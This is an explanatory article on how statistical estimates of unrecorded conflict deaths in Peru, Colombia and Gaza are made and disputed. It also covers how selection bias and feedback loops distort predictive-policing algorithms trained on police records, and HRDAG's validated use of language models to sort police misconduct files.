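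### The dispute over Peru

In Peru, which has no register like Kosovo's, people disputed who did the killing as much as how many died. The Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path fought the state from 1980 to 2000. For the country's truth commission, Ball and colleagues used six lists, which together named 21,951 different victims, to estimate that 69,280 people died, with a 95% interval from 61,007 to 77,552. They attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path and 30% to the state. As an outside check, they compared their estimate of 26,259 deaths in Ayacucho, the worst-hit department, with the population missing between the 1981 and 1993 censuses. The census gap was larger, so they regarded their estimate as a reasonable lower limit, although some of the missing people may have left the department.

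The records of Shining Path's victims were the weak point. The commission's own list had 9,034 of these victims, but the other five lists together had only 707 entries for them, compared with 9,147 for victims of the state. In many places the lists barely overlapped for Shining Path's victims, so the team could not estimate their number directly. Instead, it estimated the combined number of victims of Shining Path and the state, then subtracted a separate estimate of the state's victims.

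An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each side kills 1,000 people. The commission's list has a 0.5 chance of including a Shining Path victim and a 0.3 chance of including a state victim, while a second list has chances of 0.02 and 0.4, respectively. The lists then hold 800 and 420 names and share 130, so the two-list formula gives a combined total of about 2,585. For the state alone, the formula correctly gives 1,000. Subtracting that from the total leaves 1,585 for Shining Path instead of 1,000. The actual study used three lists, after pooling the four smallest, and 59 geographic strata. These could have reduced the error, but no one could verify by how much.

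The economist Silvio Rendón criticized the subtraction in a 2019 article in *Research and Politics*. He estimated the number of Shining Path's victims directly in the 9 strata with enough overlap and extrapolated to the other 50. He estimated a total of about 48,000 deaths and attributed more of them to the state than to Shining Path. He had already proposed a different model for the commission's data in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012).

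Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied in the same journal. Ball (2019) summarises their three objections in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*: Rendón's estimates were lower than the number of killings documented since 2003, his nine strata were not representative of the rest, and his method performed worse than the commission's in a statistical comparison. The point about the strata is persuasive, because places where several organisations recorded Shining Path's victims were unusual almost by definition. The commission had rejected the same approach for that reason. The objection about documented killings is strong, but it applies only to some of his estimates. Manrique-Vallier (2019) explains in a technical supplement that the known victims of Shining Path outnumbered Rendón's direct estimates in many cases. The roughly 35,000 documented victims of all sides were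 still fewer than his national total. Ball conceded that the 2003 work could be improved, and none of these objections shows that the subtraction was accurate.

*Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) added a new list, a government survey with 20,468 victims, 12,442 of them attributed to Shining Path. This gave enough overlap to estimate Shining Path's victims without subtraction. The paper uses a latent class model, which divides victims into hidden groups, and assigns the records with no named perpetrator to Shining Path, the state or others as part of the estimation.

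They published two sets of results, each based on a different prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the data about how likely a list is to record a victim in a given hidden group. The "diffuse" prior treats all chances as equally likely in most regions, while the "conservative" prior gives more weight to higher chances, which leads to lower estimates of unrecorded deaths.

| | Conservative prior | Diffuse prior |
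|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 58,234 | 65,958 |
| 95% interval | 56,741–61,289 | 61,462–75,387 |
| Killed by Shining Path | 33,736 | 34,267 |
| Killed by the state | 22,331 | 29,391 |
| Probability that Shining Path killed more | Almost 100% | 89.7% |

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend the conservative results. Under both priors, Shining Path is responsible for more than half of the deaths, and the estimated number of its victims hardly changes. This is good support for the commission's main finding, especially since the new list supplied what the old data lacked. The total is less certain, because the two intervals do not overlap even though they come from the same records and the same type of model. Neither interval can therefore reflect the full uncertainty.

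Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They proved that a latent class model can determine the total from the lists only if it has at most half as many hidden groups as lists. With seven lists, the limit is three groups, but the Peruvian model allows many more. Beyond that limit, more data may not bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the prior can heavily influence the result. In a few Peruvian regions where many lists had no victims in common, a uniform prior let the estimated total grow uncontrollably until the researchers changed the prior.

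The choice of strata also made a large difference. When the researchers separated victims by perpetrator but not by region, they estimated 80,562 deaths. When they later subdivided some regions, one researcher drew the boundaries without seeing the results that the other two calculated. This guards against choosing boundaries that give a convenient result, but victims within each region may still have had different chances of being recorded.

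### Colombia and Gaza

HRDAG's largest project so far covered the armed conflict in Colombia. Between 2020 and 2022, HRDAG worked with the truth commission and the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court for crimes committed in the conflict, using 12.5 million records from 44 organisations. Gargiulo reports that killings, disappearances, kidnappings and forced recruitment were underreported by 40% to 55% on average. If those percentages are the share of victims missing from the records, the estimated totals were about 1.7 to 2.2 times the documented ones. Even with this many records, the estimates still depend on an identifying assumption.

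Kidnapping and recruitment add a further difficulty. In 2013, HRDAG said the method might or might not work for non-lethal violence, because a person can suffer it several times and because reporting rates are lower and more variable. It thought analysts might be able to estimate the number of victims, but that the number of incidents would be very difficult to estimate.

Other researchers applied the method to Gaza during the war there. In 2025, Jamaluddine and colleagues used three lists of the dead: hospital records, an online survey by the health ministry and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% interval from 55,298 to 78,525. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) reanalysed the lists and estimated 59,441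 deaths, with an interval from 50,708 to 68,173. That estimate is about 26% above the official statistics.

The two studies differ mainly in how they treat incomplete records. Jamaluddine and colleagues filled in missing personal details before estimating the total, while Dulce Rubio and colleagues handled the gaps within the estimation. Their new method assumes that, among victims who appear on the same combination of lists and share the same other recorded details, a detail is equally likely to be missing whatever its value. This assumption would fail if, for example, record-keepers left out children's ages more often than adults' in otherwise similar records. In simulations with a known population of 5,000, the new method remained reliable even when many details were missing.

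Those simulations did not test the identifying assumption, because the researchers generated lists that satisfied it. For Gaza they assumed no highest-order interaction among people with the same recorded characteristics. This is weaker than assuming it for the whole population, but neither assumption can be tested. The two studies' intervals overlap from 55,298 to 68,173, which suggests that the treatment of missing details does not greatly change the result. Since both studies use the same lists, any false records would affect both. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites several recent studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by Gaza's health ministry. Neither estimate has yet been checked against a record like Kosovo's Memory Book.

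## Why does the same argument apply to machine learning trained on police records?

Police databases leave out crimes much as lists of victims leave out deaths. Police can record an offence only if a resident reports it or an officer sees it, and an officer must then write it down, so the records are a convenience sample. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on policing algorithms, cites a study of American victim surveys in which victims had told the police about only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes.

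Coverage also changes when police or residents change their behaviour. Isaac describes how New York's police moved enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests rose 21-fold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, which is evidence of a new strategy but hardly of an equal rise in marijuana smoking. In Milwaukee, people in minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. An analyst with only the call records could have mistaken this for a fall in crime.

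In their 2014 article on Syria and Iraq, Price and Ball warned in a note on automated data collection that technology "tends to amplify selection bias". Kristian Lum, then HRDAG's lead statistician, studied this problem in predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. She had previously studied unrecorded deaths. According to Data & Society, a research institute, her work had centred on improving the statistics of MSE, and she was the main author of a software package for it.

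### Drug crime in Oakland

The founding study is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Lum and William Isaac ran the Oakland police's records of drug crime through an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software, had published in a journal. It divides a city into small squares and forecasts a crime rate for each, using a formula adapted from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks:

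λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted rate in square *n* at time *t*, μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no term for crimes the police never recorded, though PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

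To judge whether the police records were representative, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that did not rely on police data. They built a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with Oakland's demographic make-up, and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the number of drug users in each square.

In the police data, the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The survey-based estimate, however, showed a roughly uniform rate of drug use across the city. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that the police data already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and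 people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. Low-income households would also have experienced a disproportionate share of the targeted policing.

None of this required a feedback loop, since the imagined patrols had not yet changed the records. Lum and Isaac then simulated this feedback by adding 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged square and feeding the enlarged records back into the algorithm, which predicted more and more crime in the flagged squares relative to the rest. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find extra crime, but not how much they find.

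### How patrols change the records

To illustrate the loop, suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. Police record 20% of the offences in the district they patrol and 5% in the other, and they always patrol the district with more past records. If the first district starts with 12 records and the second with 10, the first gains 20 records a month and the second gains 5. After ten months the totals are 212 and 60, even though both districts have had the same amount of crime. Each month's records make it look as if the police chose the right district. If they had patrolled the two districts in turn, the totals would have been 137 and 135.

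Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a feedback loop also arises when police choose where to patrol partly by chance. In their model, each ball in an urn stands for a recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

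When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. The police could end up sending 80% of patrols to one district without ever learning that the two have the same crime rate. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

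Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with Oakland's figures. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, so patrols sent in proportion to crime would go to the first area 56.7% of the time. In the simulation, that area's share of patrols rose to 100%.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that these reports do not remove the loop, but the remaining error can be small. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, their formula with the Oakland rates gives the first area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to its true rate. PredPol's own algorithm was less stable than the urn model. Its forecasts varied wildly from one simulated year to another, and it still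 seemed prone to the loop when the data included many residents' reports.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police go to one of two districts 90% of the time, the method drops 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other. Survey statisticians use the same logic when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be selected. The correction works because a police department knows where it sent its officers, but the department does not know how readily people in each district call the police. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reported and discovered crimes do not reflect the true crime rates.

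### A single list

The analogy with lists of victims is imperfect. MSE needs overlapping lists, but for most crimes a police department has only its own records. Lum and Isaac could not use MSE, so their finding that the drug records were unrepresentative depends on the survey.

It also depends on the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this by citing research that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at places such as parties and nightclubs, and by noting that about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession. But a nightclub is not the user's home, and the assumption is weaker for selling drugs. The survey also measures drug use, which mostly happens out of sight, while police records contain offences that someone noticed. These differences make the size of the gap uncertain, but it would disappear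 only if nearly all of Oakland's drug crime took place in the few neighbourhoods where the police recorded it.

The argument about feedback does not depend on the survey. HRDAG points out that even representative records become unrepresentative if patrols add to them unevenly and the police then use them to plan the next patrols.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, an article for The Appeal, Lum and Isaac answered that they chose drugs because public health data offered a comparison, which is harder to find for violent or property crime. That is a good reason for the choice, but the Oakland figures may not hold for burglary. National victim surveys can estimate how many burglaries go unreported nationwide, but not in each neighbourhood.

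*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for signs of uneven recording within the police data by comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but the paper does not treat it as an estimate of missing crime. If similar areas all under-report the same offences, the comparison could miss the problem.

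### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied to critics that the company used crimes reported by victims, who are likely to call the police about a burglary or a stolen car. This is a serious objection to applying the Oakland result to PredPol's normal use. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for around 80% of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6%. Because officers discover so few of these crimes, patrols have less influence on the records.

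HRDAG answers that residents' reports are uneven too. It adds that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, although the article called them arrests for simplicity. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that people are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Akpinar and colleagues tested the effect of uneven reporting in a simulation of Bogotá. They generated artificial crimes, removed some according to each district's reporting rate, and found that two different models predicted too few hotspots where victims reported less.

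The main field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, without knowing whether PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when an analyst did. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of them co-founded PredPol and were directors.

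The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested in the short term. It cannot show that either method was fair, because the comparison would not reveal a bias shared by the analysts' maps and the algorithm's maps. Brantingham and colleagues also say that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were systematically biased. The trial did not test long-run feedback either. Days using the analysts' maps and days using the algorithm's maps alternated at random in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records could have affected both.

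Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to more crime in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per recorded crime there were similar to those in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third. They also warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police apply such methods to arrests or to offences where officers have more discretion, which puts them close to Lum and Isaac on drug crime.

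In 2021 the debate moved from simulations to forecasts that police had received. The Markup (2021), a news outlet working with Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent differences by race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. The journalist Jesse Singal objected that unequal predictions could be accurate if crime was unequal, and that the investigation had not checked their accuracy. *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (Singal, 2022) cites national figures showing that 54% of black victims of violent crime and 46% of white victims reported it to the police. Black people were also about 2.2 times as likely to be victims of a completed violent crime.

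Adjusting that difference for the reporting rates (2.2 × 54/46) gives a ratio of about 2.6 in the records. On these figures, uneven reporting exaggerates a real difference. However, the figures are national averages and may not hold in any one neighbourhood. Isaac also cites studies in which non-white victims were less likely to report crime, which would make the error run in the opposite direction.

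Checking the accuracy of crime predictions is difficult. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) notes that PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, said that patrols prevented some of the crimes it predicted. If an officer visits a predicted location and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. To tell which, researchers need to know when officers visited and how long they stayed, but most departments did not provide those records.

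A simulation of Baltimore, where police began using predictive models around 2018, gave more mixed results than the work on Oakland. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with hot spots policing, an older approach that uses simple statistics to send officers to areas with high recorded crime. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the feedback loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city and its records, and returning to hot spots policing would not solve the problem.

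Some cities have rejected predictive policing software. Oakland budgeted $158,400 for PredPol but cancelled the purchase after an internal committee raised concerns about minority neighbourhoods and found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that same year, and Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021.

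### Language models and misconduct files

HRDAG objects to drawing conclusions about crime from unrepresentative records, not to machine learning itself. It uses software to match records of the dead and, more recently, large language models (LLMs) to sort files on police misconduct in California. A 2018 state law gave the public access to many of these files on request. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) describes how the group and its partners requested files from nearly 700 agencies and opened a searchable database in August 2025.

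The documents arrived with little indication of which belonged together. The models extracted names, dates and places, which the team used to group documents, such as a police report and a coroner's report, into more than 15,000 incidents. Other models improved the search results and found private details to remove. HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) explains that people read a sample of the original documents and recorded the correct answers, and the team checked the models against those answers. Lum and Isaac had no comparable way to check which drug crimes the police had missed.

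The team favoured precision (the share of the models' labels that are correct) over recall (the share of all relevant records that the models find). This suits a researcher looking for cases, because a wrong label wastes time and may lead to a false conclusion. It is less suitable for counting. If the models missed more records from agencies that send poor scans, for example, a comparison of agencies based on the labels would have its own selection bias.

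HRDAG still divides such work between people and machines. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes using language models, human reviewers and a one-megabyte classifier to find the notices that tell officers they are under investigation. These notices are valuable because they give the date an investigation began, list the original allegations and identify the officer as its subject rather than a witness.

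Sorting the files cannot recover those that an agency withheld, so the team compares the files with state databases on use of force, deaths in custody and civilian complaints. This can reveal incidents missing from an agency's response. HRDAG notes that such comparisons can also be used to estimate the number of unreported incidents. But police agencies supply information for both the files and the databases, so an agency that hides an incident from one may hide it from the other. This positive dependence would make a two-list estimate too low.
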